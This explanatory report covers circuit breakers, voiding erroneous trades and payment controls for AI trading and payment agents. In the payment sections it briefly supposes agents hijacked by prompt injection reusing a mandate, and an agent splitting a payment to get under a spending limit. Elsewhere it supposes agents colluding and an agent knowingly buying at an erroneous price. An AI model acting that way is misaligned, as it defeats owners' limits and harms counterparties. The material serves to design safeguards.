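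Under the rules in force when the SEC gave those approvals, the price bands and market-wide halts cover only the regular session from 9:30 a.m. to 4:00 p.m., so neither would apply if a share fell 30% at 2 a.m. Overnight protection comes mostly from price limits that individual venues choose to apply, though a share's home exchange can also halt trading in it while important news is pending. S&P 500 futures have their own overnight limit, which prevents trades more than 7% from a reference price but allows trading to continue within that range.

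Fewer people trade at night, so an order of a given size moves the price further, and fewer staff are watching. An agent that runs around the clock could therefore do the most damage in the hours when the common halts are weakest. The market-wide thresholds are measured from the previous day's close, so they still count an overnight fall once the regular session opens, but by then the overnight trades are on their way to settlement.

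### Four halts in March 2020

The current US thresholds have triggered market-wide halts on only four days, all at the start of the COVID pandemic. Each time, the index fell by 7%, the first threshold, but did not reach the second, 13%.

| Date | Halt began | S&P 500 at the close |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | Down 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | Down 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | Down 12.0% |
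| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | Down 5.2% |

A working group of exchanges and trading firms reviewed the episodes and reported in 2021 that the halts had worked as intended, calming the market without doing harm. The SEC made the rules permanent the next year. The mechanics clearly worked, since thousands of shares stopped and restarted together. It is harder to show that the halts calmed the market, because nobody can observe how the same morning would have gone without one. Prices fell much further after the halt on 16 March and recovered somewhat after the one on 18 March.

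MIT Sloan reports that Hui Chen, a finance professor there, asked whether the market needed to be paused so often during "a major fundamental shock". A halt makes the most sense when prices have fallen for a reason that a few minutes can correct, such as a mistaken order or a temporary lack of buyers. In March 2020, investors were learning that much of the economy was about to close, and a 15-minute halt could not change that.

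### Do traders rush to sell as a threshold nears?

Critics suspect that a circuit breaker can help cause the fall that triggers it, a problem economists call the magnet effect. Suppose a fund has borrowed money to buy shares and plans to sell some of them if the market falls 10%. A halt at 7% could stop it from selling, and prices may be much lower when trading resumes, so it sells at 6% instead. If many funds do the same, their sales push the market's fall from 6% to 7% and trigger the halt.

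In Subrahmanyam's model, traders sell earlier because a halt might stop them from selling later, and this can make prices more variable. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) develops this mechanism in a fuller model of how investors share risk over time. Borrowing is safer when an investor can sell a little at a time as prices fall. A halt prevents this, so investors with borrowed money have to cut their positions before it starts, and more cautious investors will buy the shares only at a lower price. As the threshold nears, prices swing more, large falls become more likely relative to large rises, and trading surges. These changes make a halt more likely.

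Chen and colleagues also report that market data support these predictions. The March 2020 halts can add little to that evidence because three of them began within six minutes of the market opening. On 16 March, the index was down 7% one second after the open. Bad news had arrived while the market was closed, so there was almost no time during the session for the magnet effect to pull prices towards the threshold.

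At the start of 2016, China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker that halted trading for 15 minutes if the main index moved 5% and closed the market for the day at 7%. MIT Sloan notes that the market reached the 5% threshold on two of the first four days. Both times it fell to the 7% threshold within minutes of reopening, and the authorities abandoned the scheme. In *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, Wang, Kim and colleagues examined price discovery, volatility and traders' behaviour on those days and judged the halts a failure. The two thresholds were so close together that anyone who wanted to sell after the first halt had good reason to hurry. Chinese shares were also falling for other reasons that week, so the magnet effect does not fully explain the falls.

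Evidence on single shares is mixed. *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?* (Hautsch and Horvath, 2019) used Nasdaq order data to compare the pauses introduced after the 2010 flash crash with sharp price moves that led to no pause. Pauses tended to break the price trend, but afterwards volatility was higher and the gap between buying and selling prices was wider. *Prices and Price Limits* (Brogaard and Roshak, 2016) found that price limits made extreme moves rarer and less severe, which suggests that traders hold back near a limit instead of pushing the price towards it (the "magnet effect").

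These results can be compatible. A single-share band resets as the price moves and delays a trapped seller by about five minutes. A market-wide halt can prevent sales across all US markets at once, perhaps for the rest of the day, which gives investors with borrowed money a much stronger reason to sell early. The magnet effect is probably a serious problem for wide halts with closely spaced thresholds and a minor one for short pauses in one share.

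Volatility, rather than a price level, could also trigger the halt. In the model in *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, a volatility trigger still produces a magnet effect, but a weaker one. A trader can see exactly how far the index is from a 7% fall, but has more trouble judging how close the market is to a volatility limit. That uncertainty would also make it harder for a firm to plan what its agents should do.

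### Pausing a panic or trapping the sellers

*Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) compares a falling share market with a bank run. Depositors may withdraw money from a sound bank because they expect others to, and shareholders may sell for the same reason. If they do, a pause can help everyone, because it gives buyers time to find the money and exchanges time to announce that a strange price came from one firm's error. The reopening auction also brings buyers and sellers together at one moment, so a large order meets more of the available demand.

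The main drawback of a halt is that people who need to trade cannot. Dealers who normally stand ready to buy also withdraw if they cannot offset their risk with another trade, as happened on 24 August 2015. The S&P 500 fell about 5% soon after opening, not enough for a market-wide halt, but exchanges paused 471 shares and funds a total of 1,278 times. Many of the pauses hit exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares. Dealers value these funds using the prices of the shares inside them, and some of those shares had not opened or were paused. Dealers withdrew or offered very low prices, and some funds traded far below the value of their holdings, which led to further pauses.

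Halts are easiest to justify when the problem is a sudden, isolated error. The price band in the earlier example stops the faulty agent from selling 12,000 shares at $46 or less, and it delays everyone else by only a few minutes. The benefit is much less certain when real news drives a broad fall in prices.

Faster software weakens one of the traditional arguments for trading halts. A 15-minute halt gives people time to calm down and read the news, but a trading agent could reconsider in a second and reach the same conclusion. The pause is still useful to the agent's supervisors if they are present and have the authority to change its instructions.

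### Could a halt single out faulty AI?

Existing trading halts would stop a market meltdown caused by AI once prices had fallen far enough. In a June 2026 speech, Breeden asked whether markets also need a guardrail against faulty models. She described the broader problem as whether the system can "observe and contain" agents' behaviour, as well as whether each firm can use its models well. Seers, reporting for Reuters, described the speech as a potential shift by the Bank of England, which had insisted for years that existing rules were enough.

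A price trigger depends on a public number and needs no explanation for the fall. A trigger for faulty AI would have to use three other facts, each much harder to obtain:

- **Which orders came from AI agents.** EU trading records already identify the algorithm behind an order, but with codes that each firm assigns for itself. They do not show that agents at 20 firms use the same language model. And where AI only supplies the signals, an ordinary algorithm places the orders.
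- **Whether the agents are acting for a common reason.** They might share a model, a data supplier or a false news report. Heavy selling by many agents is not enough to prove this, since people also sell together.
- **Whether that reason is a fault.** Suppose agents dump bank shares after reading that a large lender has collapsed. If the report is true, their selling moves prices towards the right level. If somebody forged it, a halt would give people time to expose the forgery. The orders look identical in the two cases.

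Even a perfect test for faulty models would not prevent every crash. The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) warned that agents doing exactly what their owners intended could still destabilize markets together. For example, if ten thousand agents each had a sensible instruction to sell when a client's losses reach 10%, their combined sales could cause a crash even though none of the agents was faulty.

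A more practical trigger might be unusual agreement among agents' orders. If 55% of their orders are normally sales, a sudden jump to 90% across dozens of firms could alert the authorities before prices had moved very far. This trigger would also give false alarms whenever real bad news arrived. And if it were public, agents could learn to anticipate it, which would recreate the magnet effect with faster traders.

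The authorities would then have to choose whom to stop. Halting everyone also stops the people and programs willing to buy. Halting only AI agents requires reliable labels to identify them, and gives firms a reason to avoid the label. It could also remove buyers when they are most needed, if agents had by then taken over much of market making.

The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a February 2026 discussion of some of these problems by industry and academic experts who advise the Bank and the FCA. According to the minutes, agents may make decisions so quickly that kill switches and circuit breakers struggle to keep up. Some members worried that using a kill switch to shut down one system might also block payments across the financial system. Others asked whether AI posed a new risk compared with earlier trading algorithms. These are individual opinions,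 and the minutes give no test results, but the point about payments is a strong argument for a narrow halt. Stopping share trades for 15 minutes is routine compared with stopping the payments that firms need to meet their obligations.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, a paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City's Jackson Hole symposium, Brunnermeier (2026) proposes dividing markets so that a human fallback survives. He expects agents to learn how people think while people cannot reliably predict the agents. A halt stops everyone from trading, whereas a separate human market could in principle stay open. To be useful in a crisis, that market would have to attract enough trading in normal times, but most traders prefer the market where everyone else already trades.

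### What simulations of herding have found

Nobody can test an AI-specific halt on a real crash, so central banks are turning to simulations. In April 2026, Breeden told a parliamentary committee that the Bank of England's tests would focus on herding, in which many traders do the same thing at once and deepen a sell-off (Bruce, 2026, *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*).

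The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, launched the main public project, Logos, with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank on 4 June 2026. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated market where some portfolio managers follow fixed rules and others are language models. Researchers will compare how the two groups interpret information, divide their money and respond to limits, and look for conditions that make their decisions more alike. BIS also plans to study whether stress amplifies the agents' behaviour and whether outside interventions can change it. A halt could be one such intervention. BIS has published the design but no findings, and Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) still described the work as under way in late November.

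In *Ex Machina*, European Central Bank economists Anand, Kazinnik, Leonello and Panetti report a simpler experiment, which Mint describes in *Recall Black Monday?*. They simulated investors who could leave their money in a fund or withdraw it. As in a bank run, withdrawals by some investors made staying less attractive for the rest. The economists tried two kinds of AI investor.

The first kind used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method in which a program repeats a choice many times and comes to favour whichever option has earned the most. These investors tended to act in unison and leaned towards pessimism, so they might all withdraw from a fund that was basically sound. Language models reasoned more like the investors in an economics textbook and did not withdraw without cause. But they formed different expectations of what the others would do, which led to partial withdrawals that were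 hard to predict.

Trading halts work better against mass withdrawals than scattered ones. A mass withdrawal is easy to recognize, and a pause can interrupt it. Scattered withdrawals may never reach the threshold for a halt, even if they do harm. But the experiment involved a single choice about a fund, while real trading agents choose among thousands of shares and can react to each other within seconds.

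Other research suggests that language models are less likely to disagree. Klement's *The downside of AI for investment analysis* summarizes a study in which Andrew Lo of MIT and colleagues gave seven language models 64 scenarios about a share, varying analysts' opinions, recent price moves, valuation and volatility. More capable models gave more similar estimates of how far the price was from the share's true value, even when the inputs changed. Spreading money over more shares reduced the risk of a portfolio built on the models' advice, but only down to a certain level.

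The two studies asked the models for different things. In the fund experiment, the outcome depended on what each agent expected the others to do, and the language models' guesses differed. Lo and his colleagues asked what a share was worth, and similar training may well produce similar answers to that question. Agents could therefore agree about which shares to own but disagree about when to pull out. Such a market might look calm for a long time while many investors built up the same positions. A model whose answers change little when its inputs change is less likely to start a panic, but its owner may still have to sell when losses mount.

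Simulation results also depend on the language models used. A new model may behave differently from one tested a year earlier, so a threshold based on the old results could be wrong by the time it is needed.

### What the authorities have done since June

UK regulators have mostly gathered information. The Bank and the FCA surveyed financial firms about their use of AI and published the results in October 2026. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that the findings on agents come from the 105 firms that completed the full survey and do not represent the whole sector. Business Quarter reports that 80% of these firms used agents to support human decisions, 46% had agents that could act within defined restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and only 2% had given any agent broad autonomy. The survey covers all financial services, so the share of firms that let agents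 trade freely may be lower than 2%.

Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, told members of Parliament on 13 October that the regulator was not currently asking for new powers over AI. According to Legal 500, the FCA has since confirmed that its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near-misses. Reports made after an incident cannot trigger a halt, but they could show how often agents at different firms fail for the same reason. A regulator would need to know that before setting any threshold.

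The Bank may also run an exercise on a crisis caused by AI. In these exercises, banks, insurers and funds work through the same hypothetical shock and respond to one another's actions. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026), a Bloomberg report, says that AI-driven turmoil was one option for the next exercise, though the Bank had made no decision. The current exercise, on private markets, will not finish until 2027.

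Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's stability committee, warned in November that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Four days later, Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, raised a similar worry about herd-like trading. CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* reports that he also feared agents could speed up bank runs by moving customers' deposits, which a stock exchange halt would not stop.

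The Bank of England's committee discussed agents again on 19 November. It concluded that their use in the most important parts of the financial system still appeared limited, but that safeguards had to keep pace as firms gave agents more authority. It said that controls within firms would need to evolve, and that the adequacy of system-wide safeguards "would need to be assessed". The Bank recorded no decision on whether to create an AI-specific halt and set no date for the assessment.

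## Can an executed trade be cancelled before it settles?

Kill switches and trading halts don't undo earlier trades, so a firm whose agent has already bought or sold by mistake has to undo that trade separately. In the US, its best chance to do so usually expires 30 minutes after the trade, even though shares take a day or two to settle. Proving that the agent made a mistake is not enough to get the trade undone.

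### Why a trade binds at once

When an exchange matches two orders, it creates a contract. The two sides perform that contract at settlement, and the wait beforehand doesn't give either of them a right to withdraw. If the fund whose agent sold 600 shares at $50 could cancel before settlement, it would keep the sale when the price fell and cancel it when the price rose. If the shares were at $55 the next morning, cancelling would gain the fund $3,000 at the buyer's expense.

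Faster settlement leaves people less time to spot an error and arrange a correction, but it doesn't remove any right to cancel. US share trades have settled one business day after the trade, known as T+1, since 28 May 2024, according to guidance from the SEC. The EU still allows two days but will move to T+1 on 11 October 2027, according to Cyprus Mail's *EU sets October 2027 deadline for single-day trade settlement shift* (2026). The UK government published a draft law in November 2025 to adopt T+1 on the same date, according to the FCA's *Government publishes draft Statutory Instrument on T+1 settlement*. Legal 500's *Getting Set For T+1* (2026) explains that from 7 December 2026, professional clients in the EU must generally send their written allocations and confirmations by 23:00 Central European Time on the day of the trade.

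The simplest correction is for both sides to agree to cancel the trade. This works best when they know each other, for example when a fund and a dealer can both see that a message contained the wrong quantity. On an exchange, the fund does not know who bought its shares, and a buyer who is making a profit has little reason to give it up. The fund can buy 600 shares back, but it then has two trades instead of none and bears any change in price between them.

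### When an exchange will void a trade

US exchanges can void a trade that is "clearly erroneous", meaning it has an obvious error in a term such as the price, the number of shares or the identity of the security. The TRADE reports that before the exchanges adopted common rules, their policies differed, and some cancelled trades only when the price had passed an objective threshold. The SEC was concerned that in automated, interconnected markets, an erroneous trade on one exchange could set off errors on others.

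The decision now depends mainly on how far the trade's price was from a reference price, usually the price of the previous trade. The percentages below come from FINRA's *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities* and, for the cheaper shares, from CertFuel, a study site for securities exams. FINRA is the industry body that oversees US brokers, and its rule covers trades made away from exchanges. The exchanges' own rules are similar.

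| Reference price or type of event | Regular session | Other hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to $25 | 10% | 20% |
| $25.01 to $50 | 5% | 10% |
| Above $50 | 3% | 6% |
| 5 to 19 securities within five minutes | 10% | 10% |
| 20 or more securities within five minutes | 30% | 30% |

Suppose an agent sells 1,000 shares at 7 p.m., when the last trade was at $60. The 6% threshold is then $56.40. If the agent sells at $56.50, which is 5.8% below the last price, the trade stands and the agent's owner loses $3,500 relative to that price. If it sells at $56.30, which is 6.2% below, the exchange can void the trade, which would save the owner $3,700.

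The owner would also have to act quickly, because IEX's *Clearly Erroneous Rule* requires a request for review to arrive within 30 minutes of the trade. The request must give the trade's time, security, number of shares, price and side, and the factual basis for believing it was an error. The owner usually has to go through a broker, since only members deal with the exchange directly. The exchange then notifies the other side, generally within another 30 minutes. Under NYSE rules, an official may ask both sides for supporting information, and each can ask to see what the other supplied.

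An owner who discovers the 7 p.m. sale the next morning has therefore missed the deadline. Officials can also start a review themselves, but they are more likely to notice a disturbance across the market than one customer's bad sale. According to CertFuel, a FINRA officer ordinarily acts within 30 minutes of learning of a trade and, even in extraordinary circumstances, has only until the start of trading. Anyone who runs an agent overnight would need an alarm that can prepare the request, or a person awake to send it.

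The percentages in the table matter most outside the regular session. During the session, price bands on most US-listed shares should prevent a badly priced trade from executing at all. Since 2022, exchanges have reviewed regular-session trades in these shares only in narrow cases, such as when a system fault lets a trade execute outside the band or a venue executes a trade after a halt has begun.

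An agent that sells 100 times the intended number of shares at ordinary prices will rarely get the trades cancelled, because they don't meet the price test. Exchanges in Europe have more discretion, because EU law requires them to be able to cancel trades in exceptional cases but sets no common percentages. When Citigroup's mistaken basket drove down Nordic share prices in 2022, Nasdaq did not cancel the trades on its exchanges there.

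### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The rule for events in 20 or more securities was a response to the flash crash. That afternoon, when traders were already nervous, a fund manager's algorithm began selling 75,000 S&P 500 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. It was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. Other traders bought the contracts and quickly resold them, which raised the volume and made the algorithm sell faster. Researchers still disagree about how much this order contributed to the crash.

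Many of the firms that normally stood ready to buy shares withdrew. Orders to sell at any price then reached placeholder bids that nobody had expected to be used, some as low as one cent. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture, which had been trading at about $40, briefly sold for one cent. The Dow Jones index was down about 9% on the day at its lowest point and recovered most of that loss within minutes.

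After the close, the exchanges and FINRA agreed to void every trade made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at a price at least 60% above or below the share's price at 2:40. They cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities. If a share had been at $40 at 2:40, a purchase at $15 was voided but one at $17 stood. Trades in Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company, also stood, although its shares had fallen by more than a third.

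The exchanges chose the 60% line only after the trading was over, so anyone who bought during the crash could not have known whether the purchase would stand. Suppose a trader bought the $40 share at $15 and resold it at $30 as prices recovered. The exchange would void the purchase but not the sale, and the trader would have to deliver a share they didn't own. Buying one at $40 would turn an apparent profit of $15 into a loss of $10. Traders who fear this may refuse to buy in a crash, when the market most needs buyers.

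NYSE soon proposed to replace its paragraph on "unusual circumstances" with a specific rule for events in 20 or more securities, according to an SEC notice. In September 2010 the SEC approved FINRA's version in its *Order Granting Approval of Proposed Rule Change Relating to Clearly Erroneous Transactions* (2010). The new threshold was fixed in advance at 30%.

### Knight Capital and later cases

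The fixed threshold determined which of Knight Capital's trades on 1 August 2012 were cancelled. Its router had bought and sold 154 stocks, so the rule for events involving 20 or more securities applied. NYSE cancelled trades only in the six stocks whose prices had moved at least 30% from the opening price. All trades stood in at least 31 of the 37 stocks in which Knight had dominated trading while the price moved by more than 10%. Knight's chief executive pressed for wider cancellations, but Mary Schapiro, then chair of the SEC, refused.

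The rule therefore helps least when an error affects many shares. If an agent sells one company's $60 shares 20% too cheaply at night, the exchange can void the trade. If it does the same with 25 companies' shares within five minutes, the threshold is 30%, so every trade stands. The higher threshold is sensible because a fall in many shares at once is more likely to reflect real news, and cancelling thousands of trades harms more people who did nothing wrong. But a fault in an agent that manages a whole portfolio would probably affect many shares at once, so its owner can expect little help from this rule.

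Exchanges have been more willing to void trades when the error was their own. On 24 January 2023, NYSE skipped the opening auctions for many shares because staff had left a backup system running overnight. Some share prices then swung sharply, and NYSE voided more than 4,000 trades in about 250 securities.

On 3 June 2024, a market data fault made Berkshire Hathaway's most expensive class of shares, normally worth over $600,000 each, appear to trade at about $185. Some customers of the broker Interactive Brokers placed orders to buy at any price, apparently hoping to pay $185, but when trading resumed their orders were filled at prices up to about $742,000. NYSE voided the very cheap trades but refused to void these purchases. The broker took over most of them from its customers and lost about $48 million. An agent programmed to buy whenever a share looks cheap could make the same mistake,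 and a limit on the price it may pay would protect it better than any right to appeal.

Under FINRA's rule, either party can normally appeal a decision to void a trade. They cannot appeal when FINRA rules jointly with an exchange, or when an officer decides that so many trades are affected that the market needs an immediate final decision.

### What clearing does to a single trade

For most exchange trades, a central counterparty soon replaces the original contract with two new ones, one with the fund's broker and one with the buyer's broker. The fund's broker then gets paid even if the buyer goes bankrupt. But the buyer and seller can no longer cancel the trade by themselves, because each side's contract is now with the central counterparty.

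Netting then merges the trade with others. Suppose that in one day the fund's broker buys 10,000 of the same company's shares for its customers and sells 9,000, including the fund's 600. The clearing house delivers only the difference, 1,000 shares, to the broker. The fund's 600 shares have no separate delivery that anyone could stop.

If the exchange voids the fund's sale before the clearing house fixes the day's net amounts, the clearing house removes the sale from its calculation. The fund's broker is then due 1,600 shares instead of 1,000, and the buyer's broker is due 600 fewer. After the amounts are fixed, the practical way to correct the trade is usually a new trade in the opposite direction, which both sides or the exchange must authorize.

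Refusing to deliver the shares would breach the fund's contract without cancelling it. The buyer is still entitled to 600 shares, and someone has to obtain them. If the price has risen to $54, buying them costs $32,400, and the seller's side must pay the $2,400 above the original price. A late delivery can also lead to fines or a compulsory purchase of the missing shares. If a firm stops meeting its obligations, the clearing house can declare it in default, take over its positions and use its collateral to cover losses. An owner who locks the account holding the shares to stop a faulty agent could accidentally cause a failed delivery, so any shutdown plan should let deliveries for existing trades continue.

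### Quoine v B2C2: when both parties are programs

Cryptocurrency exchanges have no common rule on erroneous trades, so the outcome depends on the platform's terms and on general contract law. On 21 November 2026, bitcoin fell to C$24,250 on the exchange Kraken. *Kraken to Honor BTC/CAD Trades After 70% Price Dislocation* (Smith, 2026) attributes the fall to a lack of buyers and reports that Kraken let the trades stand. A drop of this size would have crossed even the 30% threshold for US shares.

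The leading case on that law is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also placed about 98% of the market-making orders on it, using a program that copied prices from other exchanges. On 13 April 2017, staff changed some passwords but forgot to update this program, so it stopped placing orders to trade ether for bitcoin. Over the next six days, the supply of orders ran down. The platform then wrongly classed two customers with borrowed ether as unable to repay it, and automatically placed orders to buy ether for them at the best available price.

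Almost the only offers left came from B2C2, a trading firm. Its software normally based its prices on other orders, but its director, Maxime Boonen, had programmed in a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether to keep it running if those orders disappeared. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin. At the market rate of about 0.04 bitcoin per ether, that ether was worth about 12 bitcoin. The platform settled the trades at once in its customers' accounts. Quoine's staff noticed the trades the next day, cancelled them and reversed the entries.

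B2C2 sued and won. Quoine's terms of use stated that filled orders were "irreversible", and the court held that this bound Quoine as well as its customers. Quoine pointed to another document on its website, which allowed it to cancel trades at an "aberrant value". But it had uploaded this document without telling customers that their terms had changed, so it was not part of the contract. The judges added that the document would not have covered these trades anyway, because both programs had worked as intended.

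The remaining option was the law of mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side actually knew of the mistake. If the other side should have known but did not, a court can still set the contract aside, provided that side behaved unconscionably. Both tests are hard to apply when two programs make the contract with no person monitoring them.

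The majority held that a contract formed when one algorithm accepted the other's offer. The software was deterministic (the same input always produced the same output), so the judges considered what its programmer, Boonen, had known. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken trader would ever accept his fallback price, and whether he had set it to exploit such a mistake. They accepted that he had not. He wanted to keep his software running and protect his firm in extreme conditions, and he had not thought through how such a trade might come about. The majority also decided that the two customers had wrongly assumed that the platform would work properly, but had made no mistake about the price as a term of the contract.

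Boonen's knowledge matters from the time of programming until the contract forms. If he had learned of the fault that night and left his software running to profit from it, that would have counted against him. An owner who knowingly lets an agent profit from another firm's malfunction is in a much weaker position than one who is unaware of it.

Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, would have let Quoine's cancellation stand. His test was whether any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have seen at once that something had gone fundamentally wrong. B2C2 clearly had, because at 6:15 the next morning it emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance would have made the contract voidable instead of void from the start, so that a court could protect anyone who had since bought the bitcoin in good faith. The concern was realistic because B2C2's software had already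 sold almost a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges.

Like the clearly erroneous rules, Mance's test compares the trade price with the market price after the fact. But it has no fixed threshold. A price 250 times the market rate is an easy case, but traders would have to guess how a court might treat one that was 20% too high. The majority gave more weight to certainty and noted that the parties could have bargained for a right to review trades but had not. Litigation is also slow, and this judgment came almost three years after the trades.

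### Agents whose makers cannot predict them

Part of the reasoning should also apply to agents built on language models, because their owners choose to let software make contracts without seeing the terms first. Brownsword and DiMatteo (2025), in *Contract Law and Technological Disruption*, treat a party's decision to rely on technology as the central point of the case, although they criticize the judgment at length. An owner who argues that "the model did it" will probably still be bound by a trade the agent was authorized to make. The ruling on the word "irreversible" does not depend on the type of software.

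The test of the programmer's knowledge is much harder to apply to an agent that runs on a language model. Hoffman argues in *Cross-Examining Agentic Commercial Agents* that deterministic software made *Quoine* a relatively easy case, because a court could check what the programmer knew by examining the program. Nobody writes a fallback price into a language model. The developer trains it, another firm may connect it to an exchange, and the owner may only tell it to find good trades, so none of them has decided what the agent should do when ether is offered at a strange price. The trial judge in *Quoine* expected the law to develop for a computer that might "have a mind of its own".

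Suppose an agent sees bitcoin offered at a tiny fraction of its value, writes in its log that the price is almost certainly an error, and buys. The developer did not foresee this trade, and the owner has not read the log. On a strict reading of the majority's test, the trade stands because no person knew of the mistake. A court might avoid that result by treating the log as the owner's knowledge, but the judgment does not address this point. It does treat deliberate blindness as knowledge, which could apply to an owner who chose not to look at the logs.

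Mance's test would work better, because it depends on what a reasonable trader would have seen, not on what anyone was thinking when they built the agent. But it comes from a dissent, and it relies on a power to set aside contracts for one party's mistake, which English courts appear to doubt they have.

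## How can an agent's payment be checked or held before it is sent?

An owner can rarely cancel a trade that an agent has already made, and many payments are just as hard to reverse, so most protection has to come before the money leaves. Banks, card networks and wallet providers can refuse, cap or hold an agent's payment. New protocols also give them a signed record of what the user allowed.

### Where the model's judgment should end

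Davidovic and Tourpe propose a three-layer design to address the risk that a language model might make irreversible payments without proper controls. The model can search, compare and negotiate, but once it has produced an instruction, such as an order to pay a named supplier $20,000 from a named account, only fixed rules apply.

People still have to choose the rules, including the spending thresholds and the lists of blocked recipients. The rules can also use scores from fraud-detection models. For example, a bank might hold every payment with a fraud score above 80. The score is only an estimate, but the rule treats payments with the same score the same way, so the bank can later explain what happened.

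If an instruction fails a check, the design lets the system return it to the agent for revision. This is useful when the agent has left out an account number, but it also lets the agent search for gaps in the rules. An agent whose $900 payment is over a $500 limit might send $450 twice, without intending to deceive. The rules therefore need to apply limits to running totals, just as a trading firm has to add up the small orders that make up a large one.

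The design is also hard to reconcile with payment law, under which each payment is mostly expected to be traceable to an instruction from the account holder. A user who gives an agent standing authority approves a class of payments in advance and may never see the individual ones. Participants in the June roundtable summarized by Clifford Chance noted that no legally recognized framework exists for delegating payment authority to an AI agent.

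### A card purchase with a signed mandate

The Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, implements much of the IMF design. Google announced it in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops authentication standards. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that prompt injection, in which hidden text in a web page or message hijacks a language model, cannot yet be prevented, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker.

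The user's main protection is a mandate, a recorded grant of authority that tells an agent what it may pay, to whom and up to what amount. The documentation includes sample data for a purchase of limited-edition gold sneakers, which would go as follows:

1. The agent drafts two "open" mandates. One names the shoes, the quantity and the shop. The other names the shop as recipient and sets a maximum of $200. Both expire after an hour and contain the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them.
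2. An ordinary screen with no language model behind it shows the mandates to the user. The user approves them, for example with a fingerprint, and the software signs them.
3. The user leaves. The agent finds the shoes for $199, and the shop sends it a signed checkout with the items and price.
4. The agent signs two "closed" mandates for that exact checkout. In the sample data, it signs the payment 13 seconds after the user's mandates were created.
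5. The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, checks the signatures, the recipient and the amount. It then releases a payment token that works only for this purchase.
6. The shop checks that the items match the user's mandate. Its payment processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout, and then charges the card.

AP2's specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, requires deterministic code to make all of these checks, even at a company that otherwise communicates through language models. No single check covers everything; for example, the credential provider enforces the price limit, and the shop confirms that the user asked for gold sneakers.

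Participants at the roundtable discussed a case where a consumer sets a maximum of £200 and the agent finds the product for £202. They thought merchants would have to decide how far an agent could exceed its instructions. Under AP2, the credential provider must refuse a payment above the maximum, whatever the merchant prefers. The user can then approve the higher price directly.

For repeated purchases, a mandate can set a total budget. If the budget is $1,000 and the agent has spent $850, a further $199 would bring the total to $1,049, so the payment fails the check. The check works only if whoever runs it knows about every earlier payment. Under the specification, an agent must not present a one-time mandate again until it receives a signed rejection of the first attempt. Wallets and networks may also refuse duplicates, but the protocol does not require them to. A hijacked agent might therefore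 buy two pairs of shoes at $199 each with one mandate if no other party checks for reuse.

AP2 has no standard message for revoking a mandate and relies mainly on expiry. The specification recommends the shortest period that still lets the agent finish its task. The agent's app should let users manage their active mandates, but deleting one from the app does not destroy a signed copy that a hijacked agent has kept. The user would do better to ask the wallet or card issuer to refuse the payment. Once the wallet has released the token, the provider or network has to cancel it. If the processor has already charged the card, the user needs a refund.

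AP2 is new, and Mao and colleagues found no widely adopted reference implementation in early 2026. The sample programs use mock payment services. The protocol's rules are therefore better documented than its performance.

### A stablecoin purchase through x402

An x402 payment has far fewer checks. When an agent buys a ten-cent data file, it signs six fields: the payer, the recipient, the amount, the earliest and latest times at which the transfer is valid, and a single-use random number. These fields come from Ethereum's *ERC-3009*, the token standard behind many x402 payments. None of them describes the product, so nobody can use the signed transfer to check whether the agent bought the right file.

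The facilitator handles the signed authorization in two steps. According to Cloudflare, the first confirms that the payment is valid before the seller provides the file, and the second submits the payment to the blockchain. The facilitator holds no funds and, according to x402's *Exact Scheme*, cannot send the money to a different address, because the agent's signature covers the recipient.

This protects the payer from a dishonest facilitator but not from a badly behaved agent. The facilitator has no information about the owner's budget, and the core x402 specification excludes payer-side budget management, so the agent's wallet has to enforce any spending limit.

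The owner can sometimes cancel an authorization after the agent has signed it. The token standard includes a cancellation message that marks the authorization's one-time number as used, so the transfer fails if the token's program processes the cancellation first. Someone has to pay the network fee for the cancellation, and the facilitator that covers the fee for the payment works on the seller's side. On blockchains where pending transactions are public, a dishonest recipient who sees the cancellation could rush to submit the transfer first.

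How long a payment authorization remains valid depends on the service. In an example from Avalanche, a blockchain that supports x402, the authorization is valid for 65 seconds. Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, requires authorizations for its Gateway Nanopayments service to be valid for at least three days. A longer window leaves a forgotten authorization usable for longer, and it does not guarantee more time to cancel, because the recipient or facilitator may submit the payment immediately.

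| | AP2 card purchase | x402 stablecoin purchase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User signs in advance | Item, shop, maximum price and expiry | Nothing |
| Agent signs | The exact checkout and payment | Payer, recipient, amount, time window, one-time number |
| Who enforces the spending limit | Credential provider and, where involved, the card network | The payer's wallet, if it has a limit |
| Validity in a published example | One hour | 65 seconds |
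| How to withdraw | No standard message; the provider may cancel the token | A cancellation message to the token's program |
| Too late to withdraw | After the processor uses the token | After the blockchain processes the transfer |

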